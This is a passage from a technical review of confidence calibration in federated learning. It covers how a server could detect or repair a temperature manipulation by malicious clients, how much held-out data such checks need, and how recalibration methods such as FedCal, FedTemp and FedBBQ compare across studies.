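Pooling still has an advantage over fitting T in one unrepresentative domain. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) attributes this to the weights needed to correct for shifted inputs. Each held-out example is weighted by how much more common it is among users than in the held-out set. If inputs common among users are almost absent from the held-out set, their few examples get very large weights and the result becomes unstable. Several domains together are more likely to cover the users' inputs, so extreme weights are rarer.

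### Maps that could repair an uneven shift

In the balance equation, a higher true probability always produces a higher logit, so a correct repair exists for any τ above zero, but it isn't a single division. A linear map with an intercept doesn't solve the problem either. For τ = 5, multiplying the logit by 0.30 and adding 0.81 would correct both inputs in the table, but it would also turn a logit of −1.89, which stands for an 80% chance of the second class, into +0.24, reversing the prediction. This is an instance of Mattei and Loureiro's theorem on linear maps, so a repair that is more flexible than a single division and never changes a prediction has to be nonlinear.

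One candidate has almost exactly the right form. *Mix-n-Match* (2020) proposes corrections that combine several simpler ones, and its version of temperature scaling mixes three sets of probabilities:

w₁ · softmax(z/t) + w₂ · softmax(z) + w₃ · (1/K)

Here K is the number of classes, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. With w₁ = a, t = τ, w₂ = 1 − a and w₃ = 0, the map equals the left-hand side of the balance equation, so it returns the true probabilities exactly, even with more than two classes. The map keeps the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same, and the defender fits only three free parameters instead of one. In a deep network, the repair would be only as accurate as the balance equation, and the same a would have to apply to all inputs.

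Isotonic regression could fit the two-class curve without assuming its form, but it needs more held-out data than temperature scaling and can change predictions when there are more than two classes. *Mix-n-Match* finds that no earlier method is flexible while needing only modest data and leaving accuracy unchanged.

If the shift differs by class, as in the fox example, a separate factor for each class may help, but such extensions quickly add parameters. For 100 classes, a factor and an intercept per class make 200 parameters, and the full quadratic map that Berta and colleagues analyse would have 1,010,100. They judge it too prone to overfitting and do not test it for many classes.

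Berta and colleagues' practical method starts from ordinary temperature scaling and adds class-specific factors, intercepts and links between classes. Each addition carries a penalty that weakens as the held-out set grows, so with little data the result stays close to a single temperature. They report substantial gains over the usual forms of these methods. But the map is still linear in the logits, so it can change predictions and cannot reproduce the curve that the balance equation requires.

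Yu and colleagues' input-dependent temperature suits a manipulation that affects some domains more than others. But within a domain, the regression target is the same Tₖ for every image, so the regression cannot directly learn that easy inputs need a larger correction than hard ones. The method also requires labelled examples from each domain, which the server may be unable to collect. Clients could fit Tₖ locally and report it, but a malicious client could then falsify Tₖ as well as the model.

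## Theory: how much held-out data a check needs

The server can use labelled held-out examples to detect a manipulation as well as to repair one. It measures the signed error on them and raises an alarm if the error is further from its normal value than chance would explain. The number of examples needed depends on how small a shift the server must detect and how precisely the normal value is known.

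### The sample size

The signed error is an average of n differences, each 1 or 0 for a right or wrong prediction minus the confidence. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single difference. A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from the normal value. To detect a true shift 80% of the time, the shift must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

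n = 7.85 · s² / shift²

Most of s² comes from the variance of correctness, which is p(1 − p) at accuracy p, or about 0.22 at 68% accuracy. Using this value for s² usually overstates n a little, because confidence tends to be higher on right answers, which makes the differences vary less. For example, if a calibrated model's confidences have a standard deviation of 0.2, s² falls to about 0.18 and n falls by almost a fifth.

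These estimates assume for now that the normal gap is zero. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, τ = 5 produced a gap of 13.4 points at 67.6% accuracy, which takes about 95 representative examples to detect. The gap at τ = 0.5 was 3.8 points at 68.6% accuracy, which takes about 1,160. A server would detect this smaller gap 45% of the time with 500 examples, the largest set in their recalibration tests, and 13% of the time with 100.

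### Why ECE misleads in small samples

ECE needs more data than the signed error because it averages the absolute values of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 100 held-out examples spread evenly over ten bins, with a typical confidence of 0.8. The accuracy in a bin of ten examples has a standard deviation of √(0.8 · 0.2 / 10), or 13 points, so the observed absolute gap averages about 10 points although the true gap is zero. In the signed error, these gaps largely cancel across bins, leaving a standard error of 4 points. In ECE they can't cancel, so the model gets an ECE of about 10 points. With 10,000 examples the bias is still about one point.

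Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analyse this bias for the squared calibration error, which averages squared gaps. Each bin adds about 1/n, so B bins add about B/n. A correction from meteorology estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it. If a bin holds m examples and the observed frequency is y, the correction to its squared gap is

y(1 − y) / (m − 1)

Kumar and colleagues prove that the uncorrected estimate needs a number of examples roughly proportional to B, while the corrected one needs only about √B. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates from small samples were also closer to the value for the full test set.

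Coarse bins cause an error in the opposite direction because over-confident and under-confident predictions can cancel within a bin. The true binned error therefore never exceeds the model's actual calibration error. For a recalibrated ImageNet network, Kumar and colleagues measured an error of about 2 points with 15 bins, then found with finer bins that the actual error was at least twice as large. They also construct cases in which the binned error is zero and the actual error is at least 49 points.

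They solve this by limiting the number of different probabilities a model can output. They first fit a smooth recalibration map, then replace each output with the average output in its bin. A defender can measure the remaining calibration error of such a model, whereas measuring it for a temperature-scaled model requires assumptions about how smoothly the error varies. With 1,000 recalibration examples and 100 bins per class on CIFAR-10, this method left 35% less calibration error than histogram binning.

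### What the best possible test can detect

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) ask in *T-Cal* how small a calibration error any test can detect. (They are not the group that described the temperature manipulation.) Their test computes a noise-corrected squared error and compares it with the values a perfectly calibrated model would produce.

The answer depends on how smoothly the calibration gap varies with the predicted probabilities. If the gap can switch between positive and negative arbitrarily fast, no test works. In the worst case, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses a calibration error of 0.1 at least 95% of the time, however many examples it uses. If the gap has smoothness s, where s = 1 roughly means a bounded slope, the smallest detectable error for K classes is of the order

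n^(−2s / (4s + K − 1))

and no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For s = 1 and two classes, halving the detectable error takes 5.7 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for the signed error. Testing all the probabilities of a ten-class model takes about 90 times as many. A server with limited data should therefore test only the confidence in the predicted class, which reduces the problem to two outcomes, right and wrong. Lee, Huang and colleagues do the same when they test trained networks.

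The smoothness is usually unknown, so an adaptive version of the test runs with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and divides the permitted false-alarm rate among these runs. In a simulation where the gap alternated rapidly between positive and negative, *T-Cal* detected errors that a fixed-bin test missed even with 10,000 examples.

A temperature manipulation is easier to detect because it tends to push all confidences in the same direction, so a check based on the signed error needs less data. *T-Cal* is more useful after a repair such as expectation consistency, which can leave errors that cancel out in the signed error.

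A lower ECE does not guarantee a better test result. On 8,000 CIFAR-100 images, Lee, Huang and colleagues rejected one recalibrated version of a 56-layer network whose ECE was 1.57% and accepted another whose ECE was 1.84%. Sampling noise in ECE can explain such reversals. The two versions also went through different tests, because the rejected one could output only a limited set of probabilities.

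### Why zero is the wrong baseline

These tests check for perfect calibration, which honest federated models often lack. Lee, Huang and colleagues extend their test to tolerate a small error, but the tolerance shrinks as n grows, so the test cannot allow for an honest model that is always 15 points over-confident.

Peng and colleagues' lower bound on the honest error, of order √(G/2)/(μR²), might seem a better baseline. Their proof starts from the minimiser of NLL on the whole population, which has no calibration error. If each client's class frequencies diverge from the overall ones by at most G, a standard inequality limits the distance between the two distributions to √(G/2). This also limits how much the clients' gradients can differ. By an existing result on FedAvg, there is a loss function within this limit for which the model after R rounds is still at least a distance of the stated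 order from the minimiser. The last step converts this distance into calibration error.

The bound shrinks quickly, by a factor of 25 between round 20 and round 100. It also describes an unfavourable loss function that G permits, so a real federation with the same G may do much better. The last step compares the model's output with the true probability for each input, but calibration error can be much smaller than that difference, as it is for a model that always outputs the overall class frequencies. The theorem is a reason to expect imperfect models from uneven data, but a server cannot use it to calculate a typical signed error.

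Measurements do not provide a universal baseline either. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the ECE of uncorrected models ranged from 0.5% on MNIST with mild label skew to 31.8% on CIFAR-100 with severe skew. A server therefore needs a history of honest training on its own task to set a baseline.

The table applies the sample-size formula to Lee and colleagues' average results, taking the normal value first as zero and then as the signed error of their honest run.

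| Model | Signed error (points) | Examples needed to tell it from zero | Examples needed to tell it from the honest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, τ = 5 | −13.4 | 95 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, τ = 0.5 | +3.8 | 1,160 | 780 |
| CIFAR-100, honest | −15.6 | 75 | – |
| CIFAR-100, τ = 0.25 | −7.9 | 290 | 310 |
| MNIST, honest | +3.1 | 650 | – |
| MNIST, τ = 2 | −0.6 | 19,600 | 470 |

If the check uses zero as its baseline, it needs only 75 examples to raise an alarm about the honest CIFAR-100 model but 290 for the manipulated one, and the manipulated MNIST model looks almost perfect. If it uses the honest model as its baseline, a few hundred examples are enough to detect either manipulation. The alarm has to keep the sign of the error and respond to shifts in both directions, because both manipulations lowered ECE but moved the signed error in opposite directions.

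The honest baseline is itself uncertain. If the server tolerates two standard deviations on either side of the honest CIFAR-10 average, it accepts anything from −2.9 to +1.3 points. Detecting a shift beyond that range takes about 160 examples for τ = 5 and 2,600 for τ = 0.5. Because the runs with τ = 0.5 had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, some would probably end inside the accepted range, where more held-out data cannot help detect them.

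The history must also come from training without malicious clients. If they took part from the first round, their influence is already in the baseline. Earlier runs of the same task can help if the server compares them with the current run at the same round.

Comparing successive rounds on the same held-out examples measures change more precisely, because most predictions stay the same and their sampling noise cancels. If 5% of 500 predictions switch between right and wrong, the change in signed error has a standard error of about one percentage point, ignoring small changes in confidence, compared with about two for the signed error itself. An attacker could avoid a sudden change by moving τ away from one gradually, so the server also needs the long-run comparison.

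### Which statistic to track

The server can calculate both the signed error and a fitted temperature T from the global model alone, so secure aggregation does not prevent either check. The signed error weights all examples equally, whereas T depends most on examples with large logits, so confident mistakes affect it strongly. In the earlier example, where the errors of two groups of predictions cancel, the signed error was zero. The fitted T would be about 1.42 in a two-class problem, which reveals the over-confident half.

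Testing T is close to a classical calibration test that Lee, Huang and colleagues trace to the statistician David Cox in 1958. The test fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted probability and checks whether the intercept is zero and the slope is one. In a two-class problem with the intercept fixed at zero, the slope is 1/T.

Neither the signed error nor the fitted T clearly needs less held-out data. In the previous section's idealised example, with a quarter of clients at τ = 5, detecting the signed error of −5.9 points takes roughly 230 examples, and showing that T differs from one takes roughly 200. But T depends more on which examples the server holds. As the share of harder inputs rises from 10% to 90%, the fitted T falls from 2.33 to 1.47, while over-confidence only rises from 5.1 to 6.7 points. T is also unreliable in very small sets. At the honest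 MNIST model's accuracy, a set of 20 examples has about a 17% chance of containing no mistakes, in which case the fitted T goes to zero. The signed error is therefore the better main alarm, with T as a second check for errors that cancel out in the signed error.

Fitting T to each client's model before averaging could give a stronger signal and identify the client responsible. In the earlier averaging example, the malicious client's model needed T = 5, but the average needed only T = 2. The difference would be smaller in practice, since every client starts the round from the same global model and may take only a few training steps. Honest clients would differ too, because a client with mostly cat photos may return a model that is too confident about cats. The server could compare each client's T with the other clients' values in the same round and with that client's past values, but a client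 that uses a low τ to speed up training would still look suspicious.

Lee and colleagues tested three robust aggregation rules and four ways of recalibrating the global model as defences, but they did not try this check. Peng and colleagues fitted temperatures on individual clients, and Yu and colleagues did so for individual domains, but both did this to correct honest models. None of these experiments shows how well per-client temperatures separate malicious clients from honest ones with unusual data.

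Secure aggregation rules out the per-client check, and malicious clients could falsify any T they report. The server still knows who took part in each round, so it could look for clients whose participation tends to coincide with a shift in the signed error. This would be slow. If the server draws five of 50 clients per round, each client takes part in about ten of 100 rounds, always with four others who also affect the result.

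### Repeated tests and unrepresentative examples

A server that tests the model after every round will eventually raise a false alarm. With 100 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors and increases the required sample sizes by a factor of 2.4, from 95 to about 230 and from 1,160 to about 2,770. Testing five client models in each of 100 rounds takes 500 tests, which increases the original sample sizes by a factor of 2.9.

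Tests that reuse one held-out set are not independent, because an unlucky selection of examples pushes many of the results in the same direction. The chance of a false alarm is then lower than 99.4%, and the correction is stricter than necessary. For the same reason, alarms in several consecutive rounds are weaker confirmation than they appear. The server should also use separate examples for fitting T and for checking the result. Expectation consistency, for example, makes the signed error zero on the fitting set, so a check of that error on the same set would always pass.

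Enlarging an unrepresentative held-out set does not correct its bias. Suppose the held-out photos are harder than the users' photos and make an unmanipulated model look three points over-confident. With 100 examples, this error would usually go unnoticed. With 10,000, it is more than six standard errors, so the check would almost certainly raise a false alarm. Comparing each measurement with earlier ones on the same examples removes a constant offset like this. The comparison does not help if the users' inputs change, or if the manipulation mainly affects inputs that the set lacks.

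The fox example from the previous section shows how much more data a check can need when coverage is poor. Suppose foxes make up 1% of the photos and the manipulation shifts confidence by 13 points for foxes alone. The overall signed error then moves by only 0.13 points, which would take about a million random examples to detect. Testing the foxes separately takes about 100 fox photos, which means drawing about 10,000 random photos, although testing every class requires another correction for repeated tests. *Confidential Guardian* found a similar effect in experiments where a model owner lowers confidence for a chosen group. The manipulation became harder to detect as the researchers removed more of that group's examples from the reference set.

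### Proving the result to outsiders

A hospital or regulator that isn't allowed to inspect a model may still want evidence that the model passed a calibration check. *Confidential Guardian* provides this evidence with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol in which one party proves a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data.

The model's owner first commits to the model so that it can't be swapped later. For each example in a public reference set, the owner proves that the committed model produces the hidden probabilities used in the check. The protocol then sorts the predictions into confidence bins and adds up the confidence and the correct answers in each bin without revealing the totals. Finally, the owner proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin is below a public threshold, and the auditor learns only whether the model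 passed.

Checking every bin can expose an error that an average would dilute. In one experiment, the owner lowered confidence for willow pictures, which make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 data. The gap in the targeted bin was 58 points, and ECE also rose, from 6.6% to 18.2%. Changing the confidence of 1% of an ordinary test set can add at most two points to ECE, so either the attack also affected other pictures or the reference set contained far more than 1% willows.

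The proof's running time and data transfer depend heavily on the model. For a small network on census data, the proof took 0.73 seconds and transferred 4.8 megabytes per reference example. For a 50-layer image network, the estimate was 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per example. At that rate, a check with 95 examples would take almost nine hours, and one with 1,160 would take about four and a half days and transfer 1.5 terabytes.

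*Confidential Guardian* assumes one dishonest owner who keeps the model secret. It was not designed for federated training, where the server already has the global model and can test it directly. The server could still use a proof of calibration to convince outsiders. A client could in principle use one to show that its hidden update gives a calibrated model, but the proof would have to refer to the same update that the client masks for secure aggregation, and the client would have to repeat it every round.

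The proof also does not show how the model was trained. *Confidential Guardian* notes that proofs of training are feasible only for simple models. It also notes that a failed check calls for investigation, because honestly trained models can be miscalibrated too. The check's threshold applies to the absolute size of each gap, so a manipulation that reduces the calibration error would pass.

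## Experiments with honest clients: recalibration after training

A server with held-out data can recalibrate the global model on its own. Otherwise, the clients have to fit corrections on their own data and the server has to combine them, which is harder when each client has a different mix of classes.

All the studies below assume honest clients, who train normally and report their calibration results truthfully. The calibration errors corrected in these studies come from uneven data and ordinary training, and none of the studies includes a temperature manipulation.

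### One temperature fitted by the server

In the simplest method, the server fits T on its held-out set after training and sends T to the clients with the model. Clients send no calibration messages, so a malicious client could influence T only through the model.

Peng and colleagues used this method as a benchmark for their own, FedCal. They simulated 20 clients and trained for up to 100 rounds, with five clients taking part in each round. They used four datasets: MNIST, SVHN (photos of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They controlled the label skew with a Dirichlet parameter β, which plays the same role as α in earlier sections. The table gives accuracy and ECE in percent for β = 0.1, the strongest skew.

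| Dataset | Accuracy | Uncorrected ECE | Server temperature | Averaged temperatures | Averaged probabilities | FedCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81.0 | 4.60 | 0.74 | 3.17 | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| SVHN | 79.2 | 7.81 | 1.25 | 6.12 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.1 | 12.48 | 3.51 | 13.34 | 8.87 | 4.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.8 | 31.78 | 4.82 | 30.25 | 20.48 | 10.72 |

On CIFAR-100, the server's temperature cut ECE from 31.78% to 4.82% at β = 0.1, and from 22.5% to 4.1% at β = 1, where the data were less skewed. The extra skew added about 9.3 points of ECE before correction but only about 0.7 points after it. Most of the added error was therefore in the scale of the logits, which a single temperature can correct.

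Peng and colleagues write that a higher β means more skew, but a lower β must mean more skew, as is usual, because they plot skew as −log β. Their table also fits this reading, since CIFAR-100 accuracy falls from 41.2% at β = 1 to 20.8% at β = 0.1 and the calibration error rises. The same table gives every ECE a spread of about 24% of its value. Repeated runs are unlikely to produce the same ratio for every method and dataset, so these spreads are a poor guide to how much the results vary.

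### Averaging the clients' temperatures

If the server has no held-out set, each client can fit T on its own labelled data and the server can average the values. (The formula that Peng and colleagues print divides the logits by the sum of the temperatures. This must be a misprint, because a sum of 20 temperatures would flatten nearly all predictions, whereas the method's ECE on MNIST was as low as 0.41% under mild skew.)

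The average of the clients' temperatures is generally not the temperature that their pooled data would give. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 95.3% (a logit of 3) on every photo. It is right on 95% of the first client's photos and 60% of the second's. The first client fits T = 1.02 and the second T = 7.4, so the average is 4.2. This lowers the confidence to 67%, although the model is right on 77.5% of all the photos. The correct T would be 2.4.

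Averaging the clients' temperatures barely helped on CIFAR-100, where ECE fell from 31.78% to 30.25%, and made calibration slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Under-confidence cannot explain all of the remaining CIFAR-100 error, because it cannot exceed the model's accuracy, which was 20.8%. The model was therefore over-confident on many inputs, so the averaged temperature was too low for them, unlike in the example. This may be because the clients fitted T on examples the model had already learned. Peng and colleagues mention local validation sets, but their algorithm uses the same local dataset for training and calibration.

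Averaging the corrected probabilities works better. Each client again fits its own T, but the final prediction averages the probabilities that these temperatures give. In the example, the average of 95% and 60% is 77.5%, which is exactly right. The example favours this method because both clients have the same number of photos with the same logit. On CIFAR-100, the method still left an ECE of 20.48%.

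Peng and colleagues also tried a federated version of Yu and colleagues' input-dependent temperature. Each client trained a linear regression to predict its own T from the logits, and the server averaged the regressions. ECE rose on all four datasets at the strongest skew, from 7.8% to 32.0% on SVHN and from 31.8% to 37.3% on CIFAR-100. The original method learns from differences between domains, but a single client has only one value of T to predict. Its best regression is therefore a constant, so it cannot learn which inputs need a higher temperature.

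### FedCal's neural scalers

FedCal replaces the temperature with a small neural network called a scaler. The scaler takes all K logits as input and has two hidden layers of 64 units. With ten classes it has 5,514 parameters, so it can correct different inputs differently, but it also overfits more easily.

In each round, a participating client aligns its scaler with the current global one, trains the classifier as usual, and then trains the scaler by minimising NLL on its own data. The server averages the classifiers with FedAvg and the scalers with equal weights.

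The scaler cannot change the order of the classes. It sorts the logits, multiplies each gap between neighbours by a positive number, adds the gaps up again and puts the results back in their original positions. In the cat example, the sorted logits are 2, 1 and 0, so both gaps are 1. If the scaler multiplies the upper gap by 0.5 and the lower one by 0.8, the new logits are 1.3, 0.8 and 0. The prediction is still "cat", but its confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.53.

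Because these multipliers depend on the input, a scaler could in principle apply the larger correction that easy inputs needed in the idealised calculation with τ = 5. However, clients might not be able to learn such a correction from uneven data, and Peng and colleagues fitted their scalers only to honestly trained models.

The alignment step is necessary because hidden units have no fixed order. Two scalers can compute the same function with their units in different positions, and averaging them would mix unrelated weights. A client therefore reorders its scaler's hidden units, one layer at a time, until the weights match the global scaler's as closely as possible. This requires only the weights, not anyone's data. Without alignment, FedCal's calibration error on MNIST rose much more as the skew increased. Shrinking the hidden layers from 64 units to eight also made calibration worse.

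Restricting a scaler to keep the order of the classes makes calibration slightly worse. On MNIST, the restricted scaler reached an ECE of 1.71%, compared with 1.32% for an unrestricted one. But the unrestricted scaler reduced the share of images whose true class was among the top three predictions from 92.3% to 87.9%.

At the strongest skew, FedCal was the best of the methods that need no global held-out set. It cut ECE on CIFAR-100 to 10.72%, about a third of the uncorrected error but more than twice the error after scaling with the server's temperature. FedCal did better than the server's temperature in three of the 16 combinations of dataset and skew, because a flexible scaler can correct errors that a single temperature cannot. Peng and colleagues nonetheless treat the server's temperature as an upper limit on performance.

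They also state that FedCal consistently achieves the lowest error, but in four of the 16 combinations, all with mild skew, a simpler method without a global held-out set did slightly better. Their headline figure of a 47.66% average reduction compared with averaged probabilities is the reduction in mean ECE over all 16 combinations. CIFAR-100 counts most in that mean because its errors are largest. Averaging the 16 percentage reductions instead gives about 37%.

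### Adding up counts instead of averaging fits

Histogram binning avoids the problem of averaging because it needs only counts. In the two-client example, suppose each client has 100 photos. The first reports 95 right and 5 wrong predictions, and the second reports 60 right and 40 wrong. The totals are 155 right and 45 wrong, which gives the correct 77.5%. The totals are the same however the photos are divided between the clients, and secure aggregation can compute them without revealing either client's counts.

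*Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) developed this idea for two classes. The server first chooses bin boundaries so that each bin holds about the same number of examples. The clients then report how many positive and negative examples they have in each bin, and the server replaces every score in a bin with that bin's share of positives.

The number of bins B involves a compromise. If M clients hold one example each, a bin contains about M/B examples, so the observed share has a sampling error of about √(B/M). Wider bins reduce this error but treat more different scores alike. If the true probability changes smoothly with the score, that second error is about 1/B. The two are equal when B is about M^(1/3), and the total error is then of the order

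M^(−1/3)

Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 1,000 times as many examples.

Exact counts can still leak information. Someone who knows the data of every client but one can subtract the known counts and recover that client's counts. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, sometimes with a small exception δ. A lower ε means more privacy and more noise. The factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5.

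Cormode and Markov analyse two ways of adding the noise. In the first, each client adds a small share and secure aggregation reveals only the noisy total. This noise is smaller than the sampling error, so the bound on the calibration error remains of the order M^(−1/3). In the second, each client adds enough noise to protect its message even without secure aggregation. The noise then dominates, and the bound becomes

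1 / (√ε · M^(1/4))

Reducing the error tenfold now takes 10,000 times as many clients. In experiments on three datasets of 600,000 to one million rows, calibration improved in all settings as the number of clients increased. With noise, good results required about 10,000 to 100,000 clients, each holding one example.

A server without a held-out set could use the same approach for the calibration check. The signed error requires only three totals from the clients: the number of examples, the number of correct predictions and the sum of the confidences. The result would be only as reliable as the clients' reports.

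### Methods for many classes

Maddock and colleagues extended binning and temperature scaling to many classes and compared three main methods. Each client set aside 10% of its data for calibration, and the server sampled clients at random in each calibration round.

FedTemp is a multi-round version of temperature averaging. In each round, the sampled clients fit a temperature T on their calibration sets and send it through secure aggregation, and the server averages the values.

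FedOPVector fits a factor and an intercept for each class, so it can correct classes separately. On uneven data, plain versions of this method lowered accuracy, because a client with mostly cat photos learns a correction biased towards cats. Maddock and colleagues therefore added FedCal's restriction on the order of the classes.

FedBBQ is a binning method. For each class, a client sorts the predicted probabilities into 128 bins and counts how many examples in each bin do and do not belong to the class. The server adds up the counts and merges neighbouring bins to get coarser versions with 64 bins, 32 bins and so on down to two. It combines all seven versions, giving more weight to those with higher Bayesian scores, and rescales the class probabilities so that they add up to one.

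Binning can change the predicted class, and its independence from how the data are split assumes that all clients contribute. When only a few had contributed, FedBBQ sometimes reduced accuracy considerably. The weighted version fixes this by mixing the binned probability gⱼ for class j with the model's own probability pⱼ:

αⱼ · gⱼ + (1 − αⱼ) · pⱼ

The weight αⱼ is the share of all examples of class j that the server has counted so far, capped at one. If the server has counted 10% of the cat photos, and the bins give "cat" a probability of 0.60 while the model gives it 0.67, the combined probability is about 0.66.

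The main comparison used seven datasets and 12 calibration rounds. Maddock and colleagues divided the images in five of the datasets among 100 clients with strong label skew. The other two datasets have natural divisions. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from 1,778 writers. In Shakespeare, the task is to predict the next character in the text of a play, and each of the 607 clients is a speaking role. The table shows the classwise calibration error in percent.

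| Dataset | Uncorrected | FedTemp | FedOPVector | Weighted FedBBQ | FedCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 1.23 |
| SVHN | 2.05 | 2.17 | 2.48 | 1.48 | 2.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.11 | 2.43 | 3.78 | 2.50 | 4.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| FEMNIST | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Shakespeare | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

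The figures are not comparable between datasets because the classwise error averages over all K classes and cannot exceed 2/K. This maximum is 20% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for CIFAR-100. As a share of the maximum, the uncorrected CIFAR-100 model's error was slightly higher than the uncorrected CIFAR-10 model's.

Weighted FedBBQ reduced the error on six of the seven datasets. FedTemp did about as well on CIFAR-10, where the error fell from 8.11% to 2.43%. It also clearly reduced the error on CIFAR-100 but changed little elsewhere. On datasets such as MNIST and SVHN, the remaining errors may differ between classes, which a single temperature cannot correct. No method improved the Shakespeare model.

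FedTemp already worked well after one round, but on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, FedBBQ overtook it after about 30 rounds, once the server had counted examples from most clients. Both methods add little communication. For a ten-class model, a client sends eight bytes per round with FedTemp and 20 kilobytes with FedBBQ, while the classifier itself takes up about 43 megabytes.

### Two verdicts on FedCal

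FedCal was the best client-based method at strong skew in Peng and colleagues' experiments, but it increased calibration error on four of the seven datasets that Maddock and colleagues tested. On MNIST, it reduced ECE from 4.60% to 1.35% in the first study but raised classwise calibration error from 0.77% to 1.23% in the second.

One reason is that ECE measures calibration only for the predicted class, so a scaler can improve it while making the probabilities of other classes worse. On CIFAR-10, Maddock and colleagues found that, after many rounds, scaling and binning had similar ECEs but clearly different classwise calibration errors.

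Peng and colleagues trained the scalers together with the classifier for up to 100 rounds, because they found that this gave more general corrections. Maddock and colleagues instead fitted the scalers to an already trained classifier in 12 rounds, with three passes over the calibration data per round.

The scalers in the second study also had far less data. If MNIST is divided evenly among clients, each of the second study's 100 clients has 70 calibration images to fit 5,514 parameters, while each of the first study's 20 clients has roughly 3,000 images because no separate calibration set is held out. The second study's MNIST classifier was also more accurate, at about 94% instead of 81%, which probably left less error to correct. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The second study more closely matches the case of a server that already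 has a finished model and whose clients have little data.

### Recalibration under differential privacy

Cormode and Markov use differential privacy to protect individual examples, while Maddock and colleagues use a stricter form that protects everything a client contributes. Each client sends a vector, scaled down if necessary so that its norm is at most C. After secure aggregation, the server adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise is proportional to C and to the square root of the number of rounds.

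The noise affects FedTemp least because FedTemp sends only one number, which can use the whole limit, C. FedCal has to fit 5,514 parameters under a single limit. If they were all about the same size, each could be at most about C/74 (√5,514 ≈ 74), but would get as much noise as FedTemp's single number. With binning, a client sends two histograms per class, each with its own limit, so the noise grows by a further factor of √(2K) for K classes, or about 4.5 when K is 10.

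With ε = 1 and 12 rounds, FedCal's classwise error was about 10% on the three datasets with ten classes, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each figure equals one divided by the number of classes, which is the error of a model that gives every class a probability of zero. A working softmax cannot produce this output, so the noise probably made the scaler fail numerically, not just lose precision.

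Among methods that lowered accuracy by no more than one point, FedTemp had the lowest error on five of the seven datasets. But on four of these five, it barely improved on the uncorrected model. On MNIST, for example, the error fell from 0.77% to 0.75%. FedTemp's main advantage under strong privacy is therefore that it does no harm. It gave a large improvement only on CIFAR-100 (from 0.94% to 0.35%) and CIFAR-10 (from 8.11% to 4.42%).

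On CIFAR-10, weighted FedBBQ had an even lower error, 3.09%. In the private version, its weight αⱼ depends on how large the class counts are compared with the noise. If the noise is too strong, the method uses the model's own probabilities. On MNIST, the weighted version left the error at 0.77%, while the unweighted one raised it to 9.38%.

Both versions of FedBBQ reached a classwise calibration error of only about 0.13% on CIFAR-100 but lost more than one point of accuracy. This combination is a warning sign because an uninformative model can also have almost no classwise calibration error.

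The limit C can be useful even without noise. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, limiting the temperature updates improved FedTemp when it ran for 5 to 30 rounds, because no single client with unusual data could change the average much. The limit would also restrict a client that sends a false temperature.

### Intrusion detection

In *A Federated Calibration Framework for ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Talpini, Civiero and colleagues tested federated Platt scaling on network traffic. They divided about 17 million records, covering benign traffic and nine kinds of attack, among ten clients. The clients trained decision trees separately, and the server combined them into one classifier. Over 20 rounds, the clients then fitted a two-parameter logistic curve for each class, and the server averaged the parameters.

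The federated correction greatly reduced ECE and came close to Platt scaling on pooled calibration data. It also did better than letting each client fit its own correction, especially when the data were very uneven. Those local corrections also reduced accuracy. Using 1,000 calibration examples per class instead of 50 made little difference, except for rare classes.

Rare attacks such as ransomware remained poorly calibrated with every method. This may be partly due to the calibration set, from which Talpini and colleagues removed examples of common classes so that all classes were about equally frequent. Balancing the classes gives rare attacks more influence on the fit, but the resulting probabilities apply to a network where ransomware is about as common as benign traffic. A deployed system would have to adjust them to the real frequencies.

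### Personalised language models

In *FLAME*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied clients that adapt a shared language model to their own tasks. Each of the 12 clients had 600 training and 100 test examples from one of four tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a short message. The clients trained adapters, small sets of add-on weights, for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They compared a temperature fitted on the training examples with one fitted on held-out examples, and the difference was large.

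When all clients shared one adapter, fitting a separate T for each client reduced ECE from 21.2% to 9.8%, even when the clients used their training examples to fit it. With FedALT, which also gives each client its own adapter, ECE was still 20.9% after the same procedure. That model was 79.1% accurate, so 20.9% is the largest over-confidence it can have, and its confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every prediction. The adapters had probably learned the training examples so well that they made few or no mistakes on them, and without mistakes the fitted T falls towards zero. For another personalised method, the procedure raised NLL from 1.65 to 14.5.

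Fitting T on held-out examples lowered ECE for FedALT to 8.6%. Xiang and colleagues split each client's test set in half, fitted T on 50 examples and measured ECE on the other 50. A client that recalibrates a personalised model therefore has to keep some labelled examples out of training, even if it has only a few hundred.

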